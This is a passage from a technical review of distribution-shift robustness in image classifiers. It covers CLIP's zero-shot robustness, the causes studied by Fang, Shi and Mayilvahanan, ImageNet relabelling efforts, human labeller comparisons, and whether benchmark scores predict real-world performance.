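| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

Training a classifier on ImageNet clearly improved CLIP's accuracy on only one shifted set, ImageNet-V2, which was built to resemble ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP's robustness advantage faded gradually as the developers used more labelled images. With 16 images per class, the trained classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. With the full training set, it was hardly more robust than the best earlier ImageNet models. In 2025 scores on ObjectNet, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 also do better zero-shot than with a classifier trained on ImageNet.

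These results fit the conjecture but don't prove that training on ImageNet made the older networks fragile. CLIP also differs from those networks in the size and variety of its training data and in its use of captions, and its developers pointed out that any of these differences could be responsible. A model that wasn't trained on ImageNet can also rely on spurious features. If cows stand on grass both on the web and in the test set, a zero-shot model can use the grass to identify them.

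CLIP has another advantage that has little to do with vision, which is that an evaluator can give it the test set's own class names. An ImageNet network can predict only its 1,000 classes, so for the class "person" in YTBB-Robust, Taori and colleagues had to combine the network's scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Switching from ImageNet's class names to each test set's own raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on YTBB-Robust, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2.3 on ObjectNet. The switch made no difference on the other sets, so it can't explain CLIP's results on sketches or renditions.

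### Captions or images?

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images because earlier experiments had shown that training on random subsets moved models along the line but not off it.

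Testing the captions required images with both captions and class labels. Fang and colleagues built such a set by tracing ImageNet's training images back to Flickr. They started from the 14.2 million web addresses in a 2011 ImageNet release, kept the Flickr images in the 1,000 classes, and retrieved each picture's title, description and tags. One picture labelled "payphone" had the title "A Phone Call at Night". Removing images that were missing from the standard training set left 463,622 captioned images. The class name appeared in the text for 94% of them.

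They then trained a ResNet-50 on these images, once with captions, as in CLIP, and once with labels. The caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the label-trained model 48.7%, but both fell on roughly the same line on most of the shifted sets, so training with captions had not made the model more robust.

One objection is that half a million captions may be too few to learn much from language. Fang and colleagues addressed this by repeating the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. Accuracy rose, but effective robustness didn't. Another objection is that the caption-trained model scored only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, which leaves little room to see a difference in robustness. A comparison that starts from images on which CLIP training does produce robust models helps address this.

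They found such images in YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned pictures. CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models, at least when judged by their ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues built a rival that used almost no language:

1. They trained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture.
2. They searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text matched exactly one class.
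3. They trained the network further as an ordinary classifier, with those class names as labels.

The labels were crude, with 280,351 pictures in one class and only one in another. The model trained on them still scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it reproduces the robustness without a language model.

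The other two candidates, the text used at test time and the contrastive loss, did no better. In over a hundred experiments with different texts at test time, including random words around the class name, some texts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, just as mixing in random answers does. Models trained on ImageNet's images with three contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness. *U-JEPA* (Belekar, Minz and Mital, 2026) drops the contrastive loss, instead training an image network and a text network to predict each other's internal representations, and reports strong zero-shot classification. If Fang and colleagues are right, such a model should be about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same images.

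The remaining explanation is the kind of images in the training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this with a wider range of models. CLIP models trained on any of six web collections were robust to shifts from ImageNet, while those trained on Fang and colleagues' captioned ImageNet pictures were not. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers train on varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

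This conclusion was reached by ruling out other explanations, however, and "the kind of images" is a broad category. Web collections contain both more varied photographs and more drawings than ImageNet, and these experiments can't separate the effects of the two. Collecting from more sources also doesn't guarantee more robustness. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained on a mixture of sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone, so adding a weaker source to a better one can lower robustness.

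### What fine-tuning does to the gain

CLIP's developers trained only a new classifier on top of a fixed network. Fine-tuning continues to train the network itself, usually to raise its accuracy on a particular task. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* also reports a loss after fine-tuning on ImageNet, but finds that significant robustness remains.

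One remedy is WiSE-FT, which averages the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

w = (1 − α) · w(zero-shot) + α · w(fine-tuned)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the same size, so running it takes no more computation. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues tried both approaches on CLIP models they had trained on 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Measured against ImageNet accuracy, average effective robustness on four shifted sets was −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and +8.3 after WiSE-FT. For models trained on YFCC-15M, the figures were −1.0 and +3.3. Most of the loss from fine-tuning therefore seems avoidable, although part of the gain depends on measuring against ImageNet accuracy, as the next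 calculation shows.

### Which test set is in-distribution for CLIP?

Effective robustness depends on a model's in-distribution accuracy, but CLIP didn't train on ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy is already accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with YFCC models on ImageNet-V2 and found that which looked more robust depended on the in-distribution test set. The YFCC models looked more robust when that test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it was held-out YFCC images.

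| Model | ImageNet | Web test set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained, strong | 75% | 50% | 51% |
| ImageNet-trained, weak | 50% | 25% | 26% |
| Web-trained, strong | 50% | 75% | 51% |
| Web-trained, weak | 25% | 50% | 26% |

Web training and ImageNet training each look more robust when models are matched by accuracy on the other's data. Of the two models here that score 50% on ImageNet, the web-trained one gets 51% on the shifted set and the ImageNet-trained one gets 26%, so web training appears to add 25 points of robustness. When two models are instead matched at 50% on the web test set, the ImageNet-trained one is 25 points ahead.

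Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both in-distribution accuracies at once. If a model scores x on one test set and y on the other, its expected accuracy β on the shifted set is

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

This adds one term to the earlier baseline, so it describes a plane instead of a line. In the invented example, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.5 predict all four shifted scores, so every model has zero effective robustness.

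The plane for LAION was fitted to 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures of the two. LAION has no class labels, so the second test set was a balanced, held-out set of LAION images whose captions matched ImageNet class names. ImageNet-A was left out because of the knee in its accuracy trend.

| Shifted test set | R² with ImageNet only | R² with both | ρ of LAION models with ImageNet only | ρ with both |
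|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

The average advantage falls from 5.96 points to 0.00 for LAION models and from 2.59 to 0.77 for YFCC models. The same calculation accounts for Miller and colleagues' observation that ImageNet networks lose less accuracy than usual between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets. On CIFAR-10.2, the effective robustness of these networks drops from 3.9 points to 0.6 once the baseline includes ImageNet accuracy.

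Adding a second predictor can only improve the fit to the models used for fitting, but the plane also worked on models not used to fit it. For zero-shot LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded, it reduced the average prediction error from 22.6 points to 2.6. One exception is ImageNet-R, where those models still scored 7.5 points above the plane's prediction, so "no gain" is too strong for that test set.

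The zero also has to be read with the LAION test images in mind, because they come from a collection with many drawings. A model that has learned to recognise drawings will probably do better on them, and the plane will then predict a higher score on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still leads ResNet-101 by 35 points on sketches, but the calculation suggests that this is about what one would expect from a model that is good at web images. CLIP is still the better choice for classifying sketches, but there is less reason to choose it as a training method that copes with unfamiliar data.

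The method requires knowing what each model trained on, so it doesn't directly apply to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private. Shi and colleagues assume that the two in-distribution sets are more similar to each other than to the shifted set. This assumption is plausible for sketches but less so for ImageNet-V2.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

CLIP may simply have seen the test images during training, since most of these test sets come from the web, as does its training data. The red border on ObjectNet's images can expose a leak only to someone who can search the training images. Outsiders can search LAION but not OpenAI's collection.

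In a 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 200 million LAION images and removed about 12 million that were highly similar to images in ImageNet's validation set, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. CLIP models trained on the rest still generalised well, so near-copies of the test images can't be the main explanation for CLIP's robustness.

But a training set can lack copies of a test drawing and still contain many similar drawings. The researchers later found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection consisted of renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. A model trained on it could have learned from thousands of pencil drawings of teapots, even if none were copies of those in ImageNet-Sketch.

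### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) therefore removed the whole style instead of the near-copies. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sort images by style. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there. They had to discard well over half of the collection as a result, but this left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets the same way.

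They then trained the same CLIP model from scratch on four collections of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned sets of photographs, including ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, and seven cleaned sets of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
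| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on photographs. The number of images, the model and the training method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that CLIP's ability to recognise drawings comes mostly from drawings in its training data. Adding more photographs didn't make up for the lack of renditions. On most of the rendition sets, models trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples, whether the training set had 4 million or 57 million images.

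Training on photographs helped somewhat with recognising renditions. The model trained only on photographs recognised 17.8% of the renditions, far more than guessing would give, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But training on a small number of renditions alone gave higher accuracy on renditions than training on a much larger number of photographs. Mixing one rendition with every one to three photographs gave the best overall results.

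On the photographic test sets (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), however, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Drawings in the training data therefore explain little of CLIP's gain on those sets. The abstract's conclusion that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" fits the results on renditions but is too strong for photographs. For photographs, it is still unclear whether ImageNet accuracy is a fair basis for comparing models, the issue Shi and colleagues raised.

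Whether a test set is out-of-distribution for a model depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-Sketch is a severe shift for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, in which about 1% of the images are renditions, but a much milder one for a model trained on LAION, in which 8% to 14% are. OpenAI gives MNIST's handwritten digits as an example of a kind of image missing from CLIP's training data. CLIP learned to read text in pictures quite well, but it recognised only 88% of these digits, while people recognise 99.75%.

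### Which test sets separate CLIP models?

CLIP models are still widely used, and improvements to them raise accuracy more on some test sets than on others. One that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 9.5 points lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's best model from 2021. The gap was about the same on ImageNet-V2 but three times as wide on ImageNet-A.

| Test set | CLIP model tested in 2026 | Best CLIP model of 2021 | Gap | TPS, predicted | TPS, measured |
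|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 76.2% | 9.5 | – | 70.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9% | 70.1% | 9.2 | 64.3% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 60.2% | 14.1 | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 88.9% | 14.9 | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9% | 77.1% | 29.2 | 59.3% | 58.4% |

ImageNet-V2 adds little to the ranking of these models that ImageNet already provides. Their scores differ most on ImageNet-A. In 2021, ImageNet-R had the least room for improvement, with the best model within about 11 points of a perfect score, and ImageNet-Sketch had the most. By 2025, the best score by a zero-shot model on ObjectNet had risen by about 16 points, which leaves such models much less room to improve, but the benchmark still separates models with classifiers trained on ImageNet.

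The two CLIP models also provide a baseline for TPS, the test-time adaptation method that raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 10.6 points. The table's predictions come from a straight line through the two models on the logit scale, read at TPS's ImageNet accuracy. TPS falls slightly below the line on all four shifted sets. The baseline is weak because it rests on only two models, and their scores come from a different evaluation than TPS's. Still, the large gain on ImageNet-A looks like what any CLIP model with 70.3% accuracy on ImageNet would show, rather than extra robustness.

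### Testing models whose training data are unknown

Newer vision-language models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, answer questions about images in words. Their developers rarely disclose the training data, so outsiders can't check whether a test image is out-of-distribution for them. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead use a definition based on the image itself. An object counts as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the main content of the picture or appears in an unusual form. They reason that captions mostly describe the main objects in their typical form, so models learn less about everything else.

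To find such objects, Lin and colleagues used two existing models, CLIP and BLIP-2:

1. They took photographs with labelled objects from four public datasets, two of everyday scenes and two of city streets.
2. Each model scored how well the name of a labelled object fitted the picture.
3. A model flagged the object if its score was below 0.05 or if another class name scored higher.
4. Objects flagged by both models went into a hard set, and objects flagged by only one went into a simpler set.
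5. People checked samples of the result.

The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Each object appears in two questions, one about whether it is in the image and one about whether it is missing from the image, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

| Model | Ordinary objects | Simpler set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
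| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

All ten models in the study did much worse on the flagged objects. Lin and colleagues write that every model is less accurate on the hard set than on the simpler one, but in their own figures Qwen2.5-VL is more accurate on the hard set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects to 78.1%. Counting was difficult even without a shift. GPT-4o counted ordinary objects correctly 48.3% of the time and hard ones 36.0%.

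These weaknesses are real, but they probably have little to do with unfamiliar data. For models with public training data, Lin and colleagues checked how often similar combinations of image and object appear in that data, and found very little overlap. For closed models, they took the drop in accuracy itself as evidence that the objects were out-of-distribution, but any sufficiently difficult test would cause such a drop. One of the four sources, COCO, is also a common training set for vision-language models, so some of these models may have trained on similar pictures from the same collection.

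Like ImageNet-A, the benchmark uses existing models to select difficult cases. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other models changed the scores of four tested models by at most 2.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on that particular pair. The number of models used for selection mattered more. Most tested models scored lowest with two, the number Lin and colleagues chose, and somewhat higher with three or four, so the size of the drop partly reflects how they built the test. The tested models are also from GPT-4o's generation, which later systems have long surpassed, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

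## How much of the error comes from labels, and how do people score?

Most of the scores so far count an answer as wrong if it differs from the image's single label, even though many such answers are correct. Teams that have relabelled ImageNet agree on this but disagree on how many. For one of the best models, the new labels remove anywhere from most of the errors to almost none, depending on the team. But faulty labels don't seem to explain the whole drop on ImageNet-V2. When any correct label counted, people who had trained for the task scored about as well on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet, while the models tested beside them lost 5 to 8 points.

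### How a correct answer gets marked wrong

Many photographs show objects from several ImageNet classes, but only one class counts as correct. A picture of a desk, for example, often includes a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, each of which is a separate class. The labelled object may not be the main one. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture labelled "picket fence" in which the fence is in the background and a groom and a gown are in front.

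Some classes also overlap. ImageNet has both "laptop" and "notebook", and any elephant with tusks also belongs to the class "tusker". Other labels are wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found many tigers in the class "tiger cat", which is meant for striped domestic cats. The "canoe" class contains mainly canoes in the training set, but only kayaks in the validation set.

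*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many of these errors to the way ImageNet's organisers checked labels. They asked crowd workers whether an image matched a proposed class, but not whether another class fitted better, and few people can tell 24 breeds of terrier apart. ImageNet-V2 was built with the same procedure and probably has the same problems.

### Relabelling with suggestions from models

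Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used image models to suggest additional labels. They kept the original label wherever the models all agreed with it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 validation images to check. Five crowd workers saw each of these images with up to eight suggested labels and answered yes, no or maybe to each. The team then combined the answers using a statistical method that allowed for each worker's error rate. For animals, which crowd workers often confuse, they counted the original label as a sixth vote. They finished with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and dropped the other 3,163, which had no labels left.

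Their measure, ReaL accuracy (for "reassessed labels"), counts a model's first guess as correct if it matches any of an image's new labels.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy on original labels | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| BiT-L | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

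By 2020, the best models agreed with the new ReaL labels slightly more often than the original labels did. Gains on the original labels had also become a weaker sign of gains in ReaL accuracy. An extra point on the original labels was associated with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

This is partly because models had learned ImageNet's labelling habits. Most pictures with the label "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's choice 29.9% of the time, but Noisy Student did so 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues call this overfitting to label biases. ImageNet-V2 is a poor test for this overfitting because its labels probably reflect the same habits.

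### A strong model's remaining mistakes

Shankar and colleagues had the labels checked by three members of their own team rather than by crowd workers. The three reviewed all 182,597 different predictions that 72 models made on 40,683 images from ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet images. Multi-label accuracy, the share of predictions that match any correct label, was typically about nine percentage points higher than top-1 accuracy. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes the calculation as leaving out problematic images, counting unclear predictions as correct and averaging over classes.

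Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, used these labels to examine a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters. It had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% and a multi-label accuracy of 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 images. A panel of five reviewed them all. In one picture, the model had answered "taxi" for a car whose only obvious sign of being one was its yellow colour. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model was right.

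The panel decided that 298 of the 676 answers (44%) were correct, unclear or marked against a faulty label. This raised multi-label accuracy to 97.9%. Of the 378 remaining mistakes, 155 (less than 1% of the images) were "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Most of the 378 were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog.

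The panel also checked 100 of the model's errors on ImageNet-V2 and found that 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels. This is close to the 44% on ImageNet, so there is no sign that faulty labels account for a larger share of the errors on one set than on the other.

Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who check only apparent mistakes miss images where the label is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer. The review can therefore raise a model's score but hardly ever lower it.

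### The 2026 labels

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, avoided this problem by relabelling the whole validation set from scratch. They trained seven annotators, who worked through groups of related classes, wrote a definition of each class and drew boxes around the objects. The annotators also saw suggestions from models. They found several correct labels for 33.3% of the images and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. In about a third of those cases (3.8% of all images), the picture showed no ImageNet class.

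The new labels help some models much more than others. These figures leave out the images without any valid class.

| Model | How it classifies | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Zero-shot | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Describes the image in words, which a program matches to a class | 72.5% | 77.6% |

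EVA-02's accuracy barely rises, even though it can now match any of several labels, because it loses about as many points on images where it had matched a wrong label. Label errors also affect effective robustness, which is calculated using ImageNet accuracy. If the original labels understate a zero-shot model's accuracy by two points, the model will look about two points more robust than it is on a test set with a trend line of slope 1, unless that set's labels have the same bias.

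Volkov and colleagues also scored models on the 20,000 images that Shankar's team had labelled. EVA-02 gets 96.3% with the 2020 labels and 91.2% with the 2026 labels, while GPT-5.4's score hardly changes (78.2% and 77.4%). So the share of EVA-02's errors attributed to labels depends heavily on which new labels are used. Volkov and colleagues suggest that their stricter class definitions may exclude labels that earlier teams accepted.

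Neither set of labels is definitive. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier relabelling studies in 2024 and found that 57% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study, but that all the reviewers agreed on only 33% of the full set. The same group relabelled 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), then rechecked images where GPT-4o's answer differed from their labels. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The annotators who made the full 2026 labels aren't wildlife experts, and they were still checking their work when the paper came out in August.

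### Labels in the shifted test sets

Much less is known about the labels of ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many are wrong without inspecting each image. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer and counted how often that answer differed from the label. On ImageNet-V2, it differed for 11.15% of 6,801 images. But two models can agree on a wrong answer, which happened 4.74% of the time on ImageNet according to the new labels. Subtracting that rate leaves 6.41%, or an estimated 436 faulty labels.

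| Test set | Shared answers that differ from the label | Shared answers that are wrong on ImageNet, same classes | Estimated faulty labels | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ObjectNet | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 | 2.3% |

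Volkov and colleagues call these lower bounds, because images on which the two models disagree can have faulty labels too. But the method assumes that the models share a wrong answer no more often on the shifted images than on ImageNet. This assumption is hard to believe for ImageNet-A, whose makers selected pictures that fool classifiers, and doubtful for sketches. The shifted sets also have only one label per image, so some of the labels counted as faulty are probably correct but incomplete. Graduate students removed images with wrong or multiple labels from ImageNet-R, which fits its low figure.

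Errors on this scale could easily explain a lead of one or two points between recent methods, but not CLIP's 35-point lead over a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-Sketch.

### How five trained people scored

Shankar and colleagues also tested people on the full task with 1,000 classes. The five labellers, A to E, were all co-authors of the paper. They trained for about two months on ImageNet images that were not in the test, including exercises with immediate feedback on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys. They asked an experienced dog-show judge for help and wrote a labelling guide with entries for 431 classes.

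Each labeller then classified the same 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNet-V2, in random order. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. The median time was 26 seconds per image and 36 hours in total. The team later reviewed everyone's answers, mixed with answers from models, without showing the labellers which were their own.

| Labeller or model | ImageNet, multi-label | ImageNet-V2, multi-label | Change in points |
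|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | −0.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.9 |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 |
| AdvProp, trained partly on adversarial images | 93.6% | 88.3% | −5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |

(The changes are as published, so some differ by 0.1 from the rounded scores.)

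People and models found different images hard. Of the ten images that all five labellers got wrong, nine showed dogs and one a monkey, while 19 of the 27 that all 72 models got wrong showed objects. On the 590 object classes, the labellers scored between 97% and 99% on ImageNet and between 97% and 100% on ImageNet-V2, while the model FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

### Is the gap a failure of the models?

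Shankar and colleagues conclude that robustness to small distribution shifts is "a real problem for neural networks". Labeller B was less accurate than FixRes on ImageNet but scored 4.3 points higher on ImageNet-V2. Labeller A was less accurate than both of the stronger models on ImageNet but more accurate than both on ImageNet-V2. Starting closer to 100% therefore can't be the only reason people lose little accuracy.

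With 1,000 images from each set, the change for a single labeller has a margin of error of about two points. Labeller D's true loss could therefore be nearly three points, which is still less than the models' measured losses. The five labellers' results are enough to support the paper's claim that a classifier can have nearly equal accuracy on both sets, but five people are too few to support a broader claim about how much accuracy people in general would lose.

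A more serious worry is that labellers A, B and C had already seen all the test images and their labels while checking the models' answers, although they then avoided the data for six months. Labellers D and E had not seen them, and they lost just as little accuracy. All five also helped decide which answers counted as correct, which may have raised their scores relative to the models', but it would have done so on both test sets.

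The long training makes the result harder to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues showed that crowd workers, who judged images quickly, found those in ImageNet-V2 slightly less recognisable than the originals. Trained people with a guide and no time limit may have made up for that. Their steady scores show that the pictures contain enough information for a correct answer, so most of the models' extra errors are real errors. But the two sets may still differ in difficulty, because somewhat harder pictures can leave a careful expert's score unchanged and still lower everyone else's. Testing untrained people on both sets, as Shankar and colleagues suggest, would help.

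Models have since caught up with people on ImageNet itself. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the best labeller at 97.4% on the 1,000 ImageNet images, while the 2022 model Greedy Soups reached 98.6%. People still scored slightly higher on objects (99.0% against 98.8%). The comparison did not include ImageNet-V2.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that much of the drop on ImageNet-V2 comes from giving each image only one label. The 315 models they tested lost about 6 to 14 points in top-1 accuracy, but only 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted, and 78 of them then lost less than one point. However, they used Beyer and colleagues' labels for ImageNet, where 16% of images have more than one, and a different team's labels for ImageNet-V2, where 48% do, so models had many more ways to be right on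 the new images. Shankar and colleagues labelled both sets in the same way and, according to Anzaku and colleagues, found rates of 30% and 34% on samples of 1,000 images. The losses of 5 to 8 points are the better estimate for models of that time, though they are still uncertain because the paper doesn't specify which of the three versions of ImageNet-V2 the images came from.

### What a two-point lead can show

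Suppose a test set has 10,000 images and 5% of the labels are wrong or ambiguous. Model A scores 88% and Model B scores 90%, so B matches 200 more labels. Sampling error is less than a percentage point either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

If both models match the same number of the 500 bad labels, say 150, then A is right on 8,650 of the 9,500 good images (91.1%) and B on 8,850 (93.2%). B is better, and the bad labels make its measured lead slightly smaller. But if B matches 400 of the bad labels and A only 100, A is right on 8,700 good images and B on 8,600, so A is the better classifier. B is better only if its advantage on the bad labels is smaller than 200 images.

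That assumption is reasonable for two similar networks trained on the same labels, but not for comparing a network trained on ImageNet with a zero-shot model. Volkov and colleagues' scores imply that on the 1,886 images without any valid class, EVA-02 gave the original label about 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 40%. Their results also show EfficientNetV2 beating a mid-sized SigLIP 2 model by 1.3 points on the original labels but trailing it by 0.2 points on the new ones.

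Bad labels also limit how high a meaningful score can go. In the example, 5% of labels are bad, so a model can exceed 95% only by matching some of them. If the 2026 annotators are right that 12% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong, the limit for ImageNet is 88%. EVA-02 scores 90.7% on all 50,000 images, so it must have matched at least 1,400 labels that the annotators rejected.

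## Do scores on these test sets predict performance in use?

Scores on these test sets are a poor guide to how accurate a classifier will be in a particular clinic, factory or app. They are more useful for ranking models, at least when the models differ widely in quality. Progress on the test sets brings more progress on some practical tasks than on others. For example, better ImageNet models have helped somewhat with locating proteins in microscope images, but hardly at all with diagnosing disease in cassava leaves.

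### Accuracy, ranking and progress

A test set might predict a model's accuracy in use, which of two models will do better, or how much better it will do, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Suppose an older model scores 50% on a shifted test set and a newer one scores 80%, but on photographs from a shop's customers they score 60% and 66%. The test set ranked the models correctly, but its scores didn't match either model's accuracy in the shop, where the gain was six points rather than 30.

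Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar conclusion about ImageNet itself. They find good support for using its scores to rank models on other image classification problems, but little for expecting the same accuracy, which often drops sharply after small changes to the data. They also point out that a correct ranking isn't enough to decide whether to use a model, because that also depends on the consequences of its mistakes, whether it treats groups of people fairly, and its side effects on the system around it.

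Researchers mostly test whether these scores predict performance in use by evaluating models on other datasets, such as household photographs or medical scans. These datasets are closer to practical work than ImageNet-Sketch is, but they are still fixed, labelled collections rather than data from live use.

### Household photographs from around the world

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models, from small ImageNet-trained networks to CLIP and DINOv2, on two sets of pictures of household objects from many countries. DollarStreet has about 38,000 pictures in 96 classes from 54 countries, and researchers often use it to compare richer and poorer homes. GeoDE has about 61,000 pictures in 40 classes from six world regions. The people who took the pictures in both sets also labelled them.

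For each test set, Richards and colleagues plotted the models' accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line. They call its slope the rate of progress.

| Test set | Improvement across the models | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 37.7 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 63.0 | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.4 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet | 51.8 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
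| DollarStreet | 18.9 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

In its main comparison, the paper reports improvements of 62.75% on standard robustness benchmarks, 18.9% on DollarStreet and 33.5% on GeoDE. The 62.75% is the mean of the figures for ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The paper doesn't define "improvement", but the figures look like percentage-point differences between the weakest and strongest models, not relative gains.

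The slopes are easier to interpret. An extra ten points on ImageNet was associated with a gain of about 14 points on those three sets but only five on DollarStreet. The abstract describes this as up to 2.5 times as much progress, although the slopes in the paper's table give 2.7 (1.44 divided by 0.53).

ImageNet accuracy also ranks these models well on DollarStreet's household photographs (R² = 0.93). The study's objection is to the smaller gains on these photographs, which it treats as a failure to generalise across geography.

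### How much of the difference is geography?

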